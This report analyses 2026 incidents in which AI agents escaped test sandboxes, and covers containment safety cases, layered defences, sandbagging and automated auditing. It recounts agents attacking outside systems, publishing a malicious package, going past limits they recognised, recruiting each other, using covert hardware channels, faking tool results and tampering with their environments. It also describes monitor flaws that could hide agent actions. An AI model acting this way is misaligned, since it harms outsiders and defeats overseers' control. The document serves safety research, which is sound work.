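AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

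The institute is now adding finer network controls to its practice networks, and testers will have to justify internet access each time. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Faulty tests or misaligned systems

The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools. This is hard to believe in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The more serious disagreement is about whether to blame the test environments or the models.

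Anthropic mostly blames the test environment. It considers its three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had a false belief about where they were and followed the exercise's instructions. This view has much in its favour, since a capture-the-flag task is an instruction to attack something, the prompt had ruled out real targets, and such exercises often include realistic details. Anthropic also thinks the models might never have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

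This explanation is less convincing for what the models did after they had evidence that their targets were real. In the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, the model eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but Anthropic's detailed account describes that reasoning in only two of the runs.

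Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, reasoned early on that doing so would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the date as 2026. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic notes that the newest of the three models behaved best, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison.

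Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence in the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI's agents often recognised their behaviour as unintended. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope and went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early accounts of the attack were more forgiving. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have thought of what they were doing as cheating, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts contradict Fortune's suggestion, though Carreira may well be right that the agents were looking for information, not trying to do damage.

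Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. The investigators found one agent that declined to take part because the activity was malicious. A scan of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

OpenAI blames its infrastructure only in part. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and the technical report traces the behaviour to training. Agents in training sometimes received a reward when they got round an obstacle by tampering with their environment, and such tampering became more frequent over a training run. A habit learned in this way counts as misalignment even if the models had no aims of their own.

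The test conditions also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which (about 22%) no model has ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of its commercial products. OpenAI presents this as reassuring about those products, and to some extent it is, but it also means that the models' restraint depended heavily on the prompt and software around them. A developer would want to know what other changes in their surroundings could remove that restraint.

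AISI's case is the most useful for separating the two explanations, because its network was working as intended and agents still acted against outsiders. The test was still partly at fault, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. In other runs, agents misbehaved even though they had all the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

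On this evidence, faulty infrastructure explains much of what happened at Anthropic and the opportunity that OpenAI's agents had, but it does not explain why agents recognised a limit and went past it. Testers who blame only the infrastructure will close the hole and restart the test. OpenAI did this in early July, and its agents soon found another hole. AISI now advises that containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries, which is sensible whichever explanation is right.

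### Why the disclosed cases give no failure rate

The rates in these reports are not estimates of how often test environments fail. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 come to about one in 12, which is almost 2,000 times as high.

Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but does not say how many of those runs had an open connection. The rate among runs with an open connection would be 0.6% if there were 1,000 of them and 6% if there were 100. AISI's 8% has a clearer denominator, but it measures how often agents overstepped their task when they had permission to be online. It also averages over very different models. The reported figures imply that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, while the other five models took none in a combined 44 runs.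 The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

The same problem is worse in OpenAI's case. The share of communicating agents that took part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers. Because the agents were copying and recruiting each other, counting 700 separate failures would exaggerate the evidence, but counting only one would hide that nearly all the communicating agents took part.

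Nobody knows how many incidents have gone unnoticed. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made its disclosure, and OpenAI made the connection with Hugging Face's help. A developer that has never reviewed its old transcripts would have no incidents to report, even if the transcripts contained many. Even a complete count of such cases would be of little use for judging tests of, say, an agent that maintains software, because all three organisations were giving models hacking tasks with the usual filters off.

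Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, is therefore right that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. But METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Such a log could be used to estimate how often incidents occur if it also recorded the tests in which nothing went wrong and what the agent could reach in each of them.

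## What evidence would justify relying on a sandbox

When OpenAI let its cybersecurity tests resume in July 2026, its staff had fixed the flaw they knew about but had no argument that the rebuilt service was free of others. A safety case puts such an argument in writing so that other people can challenge it. Feakins and colleagues trace the method to safety-critical industries, and a developer can apply it to a sandbox as well as to a product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) holds that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy, and testing is part of development.

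### The claim and what it rests on

For the software-maintenance agent, the claim might be that this version can attempt these 400 tasks in this virtual machine, with a local copy of the packages and no other network access, without affecting anything outside. The claim has to be this specific, rather than about "our sandbox" in general, so that people know when to redo the case. A change to any part of the setup can make the claim false. For example, a later version of the agent may be better at breaking into systems, or a new task may need a connection that the old ones did not.

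For the claim to hold, three things have to be true:

1. (Routes) The developer has listed every route by which the agent could affect the outside world, including the people who read its output.
2. (Barriers) The developer has closed each route on the list or is watching it.
3. (Response) If the agent gets through anyway, someone or something notices and stops it before it does harm.

The claim about routes is the hardest of these to support, because nobody can see what is missing from a list by reading it. The claim about barriers is easier, because testers can try each listed route. A good response can make up for mistakes in the other two, but only if the monitoring also covers routes that nobody thought of. For example, a monitor that reads the agent's actions may catch an attempt on an unlisted route that a filter on the main network connection would miss.

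A claim that developers can stop an agent before it does harm needs to specify how quickly they can respond. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the whole process takes about an hour. This would have been fast enough to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face, but perhaps too slow for the malicious package that one of Anthropic's models published. In a safety case, the developer therefore has to identify the fastest harm the agent could do and show that the response is faster. No response is fast enough for an action like sending an email, so the developer has to block it before it happens.

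### What each kind of evidence can establish

A configuration audit checks that the sandbox's settings are what its designers intended. It takes little effort and is close to conclusive for the settings it covers, provided the auditor tries to open a connection from inside the sandbox and does not just read the configuration file. Such an audit would have caught the open connection in Anthropic's tests and a similar mistake that OpenAI reports from tests of its own models at Irregular, the same contractor. It would probably have missed the flaws in OpenAI's package service, because those were in the software rather than the settings.

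Rules can also look stricter than they are. Rashidi describes a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, which found that between 69% and 98.6% of them could be bypassed, depending on the kind. Those lists came from public code, not safety tests, but reading through a similar list written for a safety test would still be weak evidence that it can't be bypassed.

Somebody has to attack a barrier to find out whether it holds. A successful attack shows that the barrier is inadequate, but a failed one shows only that these attackers did not get through with the time and information they had. A failed attack is most informative when the attackers are at least as capable as the agent under test, know how the sandbox works, and gain nothing by reporting that it is secure. Frontier models are now useful attackers too, since benchmarks show that they can exploit common misconfigurations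 to escape containers.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to have a model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape before they test it there. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and the exercise ideally takes place inside a second sandbox.

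Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish properties of software that no number of failed attacks could establish. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code behaves as its specification requires for every possible input. Later proofs established that a correctly configured seL4 system prevents programs from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

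But the proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and the small part of the kernel written in assembly language all work as described. The original proof also assumed that the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, was correct, though later work removed this assumption for some processors. The proofs do not rule out timing channels, which are among the covert channels that worried Lampson. Someone also has to configure the system correctly.

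In a containment case, a proof like this would support one entry under Barriers, the claim that the agent cannot take over the kernel. Most test sandboxes run on Linux, which is thousands of times larger than the verified kernel, and nobody has proved anything comparable about it. A verified kernel would also have made little difference in 2026, because the routes that mattered were a package service, a connection that should have been off, and internet access that AISI had granted on purpose.

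Logs of outbound traffic show what left the sandbox by the routes that pass through the logger. They are most useful when they show an unexpected destination, which can reveal a route that nobody had listed. A log with nothing unexpected is weaker evidence, because an agent can send harmful requests to an approved address, a covert channel may produce no network traffic, and an agent with administrator rights may be able to alter the log. Keeping the log in storage that nobody can overwrite would prevent such alterations. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends such storage for agents' transcripts.

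In a shutdown drill, staff set off an alarm on purpose and time the response. A real incident tested OpenAI's response on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a misconfigured network service and reached an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop did not work. Staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). A drill the week before would probably have exposed the faulty stop while no agent was on the internet.

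A record without incidents is the weakest evidence. A developer can have one because its sandbox held, because no agent tried to get out, or because nobody noticed an escape. Anthropic's tests had such a record until July because nobody had checked the transcripts. The record becomes useful evidence if the developer can also show that agents tried to get out and that its monitoring catches staged escapes.

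### Layers that fail together

Developers usually respond to doubts about one barrier by adding others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists three for the company's research systems: sandboxes that restrict what the model may do, virtual machines around the work, and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. The protection added by extra layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons.

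Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each of which fails in 1% of test campaigns, and an agent escapes only if all three fail in the same campaign. If the failures are independent, the probability of an escape in any one campaign is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A developer that runs 200 campaigns a year would then expect one escape every 5,000 years.

Now suppose that 5% of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three layers, such as a stolen administrator password or a mistake in a script that configures them all. Such a failure occurs in 0.05 × 0.01 of campaigns, or one in 2,000. The other failures are still independent and add less than one in a million. The joint failure rate is therefore about 500 times higher than the developer thought, and the developer should expect an escape every ten years.

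Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, where beta is the fraction of failures that have a shared cause (here 5%). A fourth layer would not help if the shared cause disabled it too. Halving beta would halve the rate. A developer that can afford only one improvement should therefore usually make its layers more different from each other, for instance by having separate teams configure them, rather than add another layer of the same kind.

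Nobody knows the right value of beta for a sandbox. Nuclear engineers can estimate beta for their equipment from long records of parts failing together, but test environments have no such records. The 5% is only an illustration, but it shows why a claim of "one in a million" deserves little trust without evidence of independence.

OpenAI says it has designed its new network controls so that compromising one workload or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet. A developer can test this claim of independence by giving attackers control of one layer and seeing whether they get through the rest. Attackers can also deliberately defeat several layers together, rather than relying on them to fail at the same time by chance. In OpenAI's own exercises this autumn, agents escaped from virtual machines by combining several flaws, Diario TI reports.

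The agent's ability can also be a shared cause of failure. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer has badly underestimated the agent, in which case each layer fails in half of campaigns. Otherwise, each layer fails in about 0.5% of campaigns. Each layer's overall failure rate is still about 1%, but the probability that all three fail together is now about 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 800. Nearly all of this risk comes from the case in which the developer underestimated the agent.

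### The circle between ability and containment

AISI says that a more capable model and a higher-stakes test need a more secure sandbox, but also that testers struggle to predict how proficient a model will be. It is hard to choose the right sandbox because testers must choose it before the test shows them how proficient the model is. If the sandbox is too weak, they may find out when the model escapes.

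Tests can also underestimate the model's capabilities. Testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. These errors are dangerous for containment because a low score is a reason to choose a weaker sandbox.

Apollo Research showed in 2024 that language models can deliberately underperform on a test. Before an arithmetic test, it let several models discover that a high score would lead their developers to remove some of their abilities. Some of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then did worse than they could have. The researchers had given the models a reason to underperform, and arithmetic is very different from hacking. But those models were much weaker than today's, and a model that can tell it is being tested has an opportunity to do the same.

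For now, deliberate underperformance is probably not the main reason to distrust a hacking score. The agents in the OpenAI incident did almost the opposite, going to extraordinary lengths to raise their scores. Underperformance could become a greater concern if models come to associate high scores with consequences they have learned to avoid.

Training can sometimes bring out a hidden ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to restore the ability without the password. But someone has to produce the demonstrations, which will be difficult for hacking skills beyond those of human experts.

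Developers have three main ways to loosen the circle: staged testing, safety margins and extrapolation from weaker models.

Staged testing is probably the best approach. The developer tests a weaker version first, or starts with the most restrictive sandbox, and moves on only when the results are reassuring. In August OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. The company also recommends having checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of a model in training, attack the sandbox repeatedly. Each new version is then only a little more capable than one that has already attacked the same barriers.

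The first stage can be a sealed test of a narrow question, such as how many hacking problems the model solves. This avoids the circularity for any ability that a sealed test can measure. It does not help if the model underperforms at every stage, and it can miss abilities that depend on working with other agents. OpenAI's agents passed methods of reaching the internet to one another, so testing a single agent would have underestimated what the group could do.

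To leave a safety margin, a developer builds the sandbox for a stronger agent than the one it thinks it has. An engineer can design a bridge to carry twice its expected load, but there is no comparable unit for the strength of a sandbox. A developer can instead give its attackers advantages that the tested agent will not have. OpenAI did this in autumn this year, when it gave its attacking agents the code and configuration details of isolated copies of its infrastructure.

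A developer can also leave a margin by treating a model as more dangerous than the tests have shown. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra once it decided that the model *might* have critical cyber capability. This is sensible, but it works only while there is a stricter class to move the model into. If a model is already in the top class, the developer must again guess how strong the sandbox has to be.

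Extrapolation uses results from weaker models to predict how the next one will behave. It is attractive because weaker models are less able to mislead their testers. But trends in test scores are weak evidence of what a new model will do with its abilities. Earlier models had given AISI no reason to set explicit limits, and then Mythos 5 overstepped. Extrapolation should therefore not be the reason for keeping a weak sandbox. It is more useful for planning, since developers can use it to estimate when they will need a stronger one.

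### What developers have changed, and who has checked

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that implementing them fully would be a very large improvement.

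OpenAI quickly turned its proposal into a rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company required an approved safety case for every research job that runs agents. The reviewers OpenAI mentions for decisions at each stage of development are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board.

OpenAI's main change to Routes was to remove live internet access from frontier models in training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes an "offline world", a stored copy of parts of the web in which agents can still practise searching and browsing. This removes many routes at once, but the environment is not air-gapped, because OpenAI kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports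 that when OpenAI set agents to attack these services, the agents found flaws in almost every one, which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI knew about these connections but had treated them as safer than they were, so its mistake falls under Barriers.

The attacking agents also found the kind of route that Lampson expected people to miss. Agents on separate virtual machines, with no network between them, exchanged messages through a side effect of their shared hardware. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI responded by monitoring for models that try to collaborate. Watching for use of the channel is less secure than closing it.

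OpenAI's overall result was that its agents found "no route to the internet they could easily exploit while concealing their activity", according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). There may still have been routes that were hard to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would have noticed, so the result supports Barriers only as far as the monitors work. The agents found fewer flaws as the campaign went on, which is encouraging, but they ran on OpenAI's own models, which may all miss the same flaws. OpenAI also expects future models to find flaws that nobody knows about today.

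Outsiders have examined at least an earlier version of the monitors. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and two settings that could switch monitoring off for new agents. They also estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant internal agent traffic was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

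The review covered the system as of 21 July or earlier. OpenAI has since expanded the system, so these figures may make the current version look worse than it is. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact the public summary and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

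In OpenAI's replay of the July incident, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In the September incident, the alert worked but the stop failed. The second incident is better evidence of how well the response works, because nobody had designed the monitoring around it.

Control Room, which OpenAI introduced in November, addresses this weakness. Every research job needs Control Room's permission to get output from a model. When someone orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds, even if the job's own code is faulty. If Control Room breaks down, no job gets any output. This is a good design, although a program that the agent has already started could keep running without further model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to intervene,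 and that OpenAI has published no independent test results.

Anthropic admitted in August that it had been relying largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants testers to verify the configuration before every cybersecurity evaluation, which addresses the failure behind its own incidents. By default, the only outside connection should be the one to the model. For its internal tests, Anthropic has also built a program that detects escape attempts and blocks them before they take effect. Blocking an attempt is a stronger response than raising an alert, provided the program detects it.

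Anthropic's automated review of its recent internal tests found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox software to reach something forbidden outside. It did find that models had used misconfigurations, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. These findings give some support to Barriers, but they come from Anthropic's own monitors reading the company's own transcripts. Warnings also help only if people act on them. In Anthropic's training environments, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

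Some of Anthropic's other rules make escape attempts less frequent without making the sandbox stronger. Testers should confirm that a task is solvable, and they should write "You should not access the internet" instead of the earlier "You do not have internet access", which misleads the model if it turns out to be false. These precautions are worthwhile, but they should not count as barriers in a containment case.

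Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices. Getting that commitment is easier than verifying that a tester has kept it. In August, Anthropic was still planning an independent review with METR. In October, it went further and began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*.

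An outside evaluator could check much of this without seeing a company's most valuable secrets. It could try to open connections from inside a sandbox, stage an escape without warning the staff on duty, and time how long they take to stop it. It could also repeat the attacks that led to repairs. None of the checks METR and Redwood have reported goes this far.

The companies also haven't said how much evidence would be enough. OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that the company has not described what those safeguards would be. A safety case should set the threshold in advance, because a developer that sets it later, when a model is already delayed, will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

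## How testers search for harmful behaviour

A sandbox that holds gives testers somewhere to let a system fail, but they still have to find the situations in which it does. In 2016 Christiano described a procedure that would find all of them if time were no object. Before each real task, the developer would do the following:

1. Run the system in every possible environment and keep the transcripts.
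2. If the judge finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the system's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If there is none, let the system do the real task.

This loop must end if the learner is competent. A reward of −1 is worse than anything else the system can get, so after a limited number of mistakes a competent learner will find a way of behaving that never leads to catastrophe. Each pass through step 2 uses up one of those mistakes, so the number of passes is at most the time the learner needs to learn to avoid catastrophes, plus the number of real tasks. A learner that could not learn from its corrections might repeat the loop forever.

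Step 1 is impractical because there are too many possible sequences of responses to try. Suppose the environment can respond to each of an agent's actions in only ten ways, and a task takes 20 actions. That gives 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 3,200 years. Every further action multiplies the work by ten. A real inbox can hold far more than ten different emails, which makes the number of sequences larger still. The agent also acts partly at random, so testers would have to run each sequence more than once.

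### An adversary that plays the environment

The workable substitute is a game between the system and an adversary that simulates the environment. In a test of the software-maintenance agent, the adversary would write the customer's emails, the contents of the files and the result of each command. The two take turns, and the adversary wins if the judge rates the transcript as catastrophic.

When the adversary wins, the developer adds the transcript to both players' training data, with a reward of −1 for the system and +1 for the adversary, and resets the count of the adversary's consecutive losses to zero. When the adversary loses, it gets a reward of −1. This training makes the adversary better at causing catastrophes and the system better at avoiding them. Once the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row, say 1,000, the system goes on to a real task.

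Testers hope that if this adversary cannot produce a catastrophe, the real world cannot either. For that to hold, the adversary must be able to find a harmful input whenever real use would produce one. This is a much weaker requirement than finding every harmful input.

There are good reasons to think an adversary can meet this standard. It is trying to cause a failure, unlike most of the world. Testers can also do things that no customer can, such as rewinding a conversation to try a different reply, or forcing a model to begin its answer with words they choose. But the world gets many more attempts during deployment than any test allows, some users will also try to cause harm, and there may be inputs that no tester can construct. Christiano saw serious problems with the game and did not expect it to work on its own, though he thought developers could combine it with other techniques.

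The rule for stopping is also ambiguous. An adversary may lose 1,000 games because the system is safe or because the adversary is bad at the game. A long run of losses is informative only if the same adversary has beaten a system that really is harmful.

### Redwood's injury experiment

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried adversarial training in 2022 on a deliberately simple task. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, which was not supposed to describe an injury to any character. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence described an injury, and the researchers discarded any sentence that scored above a threshold. They counted it as a catastrophe if the classifier let through a sentence that did describe an injury, so the attacks targeted the classifier.

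The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote snippets and submitted any they considered injurious that the classifier had passed. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the researchers kept the paraphrases that the classifier also passed. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

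Before this training, contractors took 13 minutes on average to find a failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they took 26 minutes with the tool and 44 minutes without it (95% confidence interval for the latter, 31 to 67 minutes). The training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but at 26 minutes each, one contractor would still find about 90 failures in a 40-hour week.

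The researchers also tested each version of the classifier on about 100,000 ordinary snippets, of which 2,447 were injurious. Every version missed two or three of these. The training made no visible difference on ordinary snippets, but with so few failures the test could hardly have detected a difference.

The classifier missed an injury in only one of every 33,000 to 50,000 ordinary snippets, but a contractor needed less than half an hour to write a snippet with an injury it missed. The contractors' snippets were quite unlike the ordinary ones, though, so an adversary who finds failures very quickly can still miss the ones that real use would produce.

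The team later said that its first public account of this work had been too positive. It had wanted a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never let a description of an injury through, and it had fallen well short. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes writing a scene with a graphic death, and the classifier gave the scene a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

The researchers suspected that much of the improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise its attackers' style. Many contractors had found a simple trick and used it repeatedly, and the researchers had updated the classifier only once during the final attack. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks, which makes it the kind of incompetent learner for which Christiano's loop may never end. With an ordinary threshold of 50%, it would have passed more than 99% of the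 tool-assisted snippets the researchers had held back from training, about two thirds of which were injurious.

In most of these failures, the classifier also misunderstood the text. In one snippet, a character is told to look at his hand, asks what about it, and hears "It's your only one!" A classifier that misses the injury there is not pursuing an aim of its own. The team concluded that future experiments should use tasks in which only a capable model can cause a catastrophe, which is closer to what developers fear from a misaligned agent.

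### What automated auditors search

Redwood tried and failed to train a language model to do the attacking, but by 2025 using one had become practical. The best-known example is Petri, whose auditor model can roll the conversation back if an approach fails. In the 2025 tests, Anthropic found models that deceived users, undermined oversight and cooperated with misuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest for deceiving users without any prompting, with Grok-4 and Kimi K2 close behind.

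A Petri auditor tries strategies close to the instructions that a researcher gives it. One of Anthropic's instructions is to lead the model through a Socratic dialogue on the foundations of ethics until it concludes that it should sabotage a monitoring tool it is about to build. Another restricts the auditor to communicating in up and down arrows. Anthropic found that auditors were not very good at inventing strategies from scratch, though they could turn one instruction into many variants. How widely they search therefore still depends largely on the instructions people think of.

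Early versions of the auditor also made some of the mistakes of an inexperienced interviewer, such as asking leading questions, giving up after one refusal, or pressing a model until it gave in. Pressing too hard was a problem because Anthropic wanted to know which behaviours occur without pressure, and a model that gives in after 20 demands might not have behaved that way otherwise.

Work in 2026 has concentrated on making the scenarios more realistic. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) points out that an auditor that builds an environment from scratch can produce contrived and inconsistent situations. Its method instead has the auditor continue the record of a real, harmless coding session for several turns. Other researchers have given auditors real codebases to draw on. However, *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor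 elicits can depend on the context it receives. Two testers could therefore use the same tool to look for the same behaviour and get different results.

### What searches missed when researchers had planted the failure

Researchers can measure how well a search works by planting a harmful behaviour in a model and seeing whether a red team finds it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* describes one such test. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three teams found the objective.

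Automated investigators did worse on the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. If each agent had independently had a 13% chance of success, four would have been enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeded. Either the agents tended to miss the objective for the same reasons, or the pooling discarded some correct answers. Running more copies of one auditor will therefore probably help less than the number of copies suggests.

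One planted objective can't show which behaviours are hard to find, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appeared only in certain circumstances, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. An investigating agent could chat with each model and then make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings and had the test model continue each as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

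These averages combine very different results for different behaviours. Using chat alone, the agent found a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a tendency to agree with users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. With access to summaries of Petri transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to agree in 41. Over all behaviours, the summaries made the agent slightly worse, because it followed up Petri's suggestions instead of exploring for itself. A developer who uses only one method will therefore consistently miss some behaviours, however often it repeats the search.

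The agent also failed when it had the evidence it needed. One model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent wrongly concluded that it was ordinary flattery. In other cases, the agent hardly used a helpful tool, or was misled by a tool into looking for problems that the model did not have.

Training a model to fix the problems testers find can also make later searches harder. Many of the test models at first confessed when asked, so the researchers used a red team to extract confessions, rewrote the answers to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten answers. The models then confessed much less often but kept the behaviour. The researchers did this deliberately, and had also trained the models on examples of the behaviour to preserve it. But a developer who trains a model on what its red team finds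 could do something similar by accident, if the training removes the sign the red team looked for and leaves the cause. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2%.

These percentages do not show how often a current audit would succeed. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one would probably do better. Each model it investigated had received brief extra training in one behaviour, which may leave clearer traces than a habit that develops over a whole training run. The investigator also knew there was something to find, unlike a red team testing a model before release.

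The most encouraging result comes from a test of Anthropic's own procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an automated auditor on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to conceal it. The person and the auditor identified all three and flagged neither harmless model. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of new research, this required a person to read transcripts, and automated agents alone missed subtle sabotage. The test covered very few models, and open sabotage is the easy case. Still, it is direct evidence that the procedure can find serious problems, and most clean results lack such evidence.

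### What the judge misses

A poor judge misses some failures and also steers the adversary's search away from them. If the adversary gets the agent to do something disastrous that looks inoffensive, the judge passes the transcript. The adversary then receives −1 for a game that it should have won, and learns to try something else.

Christiano proposed that the judge be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained and can learn enough about its actions to assess them. This is hard to arrange for a developer's most capable model, because the developer has no better model to put on the team. The team would need another advantage, such as spending longer on each decision than the model did or examining its internal workings.

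People disagree even about simple harms. Redwood's contractors were supposed to submit only snippets that they believed to be injurious, but labellers classed just 46% of the handwritten snippets in the training data as injurious. For the final round of attacks on the finished classifiers, the figure was 84%, after two other people had labelled each snippet and a third had settled disagreements. The contractors had a reason to see injuries because their job was to find them, and many of their examples were borderline. People will probably disagree more about whether an agent undermined its oversight than about whether a sentence describes an injury.

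Automated judges also make mistakes. Petri's judge sometimes described things that were not in the transcript, though this happened less often once Anthropic made it quote the relevant passages first. Judges also occasionally marked transcripts as misaligned in cases the scoring rules explicitly excluded. Anthropic advises users to check their judge against transcripts that people have read. It also warns that Petri's overall scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they average over many scenarios that make no attempt to bring out the behaviour in question. A score near zero therefore does not show that the behaviour is absent.

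Testers who check the judge should measure both how often it passes harmful transcripts and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose a search produces 10,000 transcripts, ten of them harmful, and the judge passes 20% of harmful transcripts and flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about eight harmful transcripts and 100 harmless ones. A person who reads all 108 will find the eight harmful ones, but fewer than one flag in ten will be correct, and a tired reader may start to dismiss them.

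Those ten harmful transcripts may also all show the same behaviour. If the judge doesn't recognise that behaviour, it will probably pass all ten, even though its average error rate is 20%. Error rates also apply only to the kind of transcript they were measured on. A judge that does well on simulated chats may do much worse on transcripts of an agent that fakes its tools' results, as some of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

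### What a report of a clean result has to state

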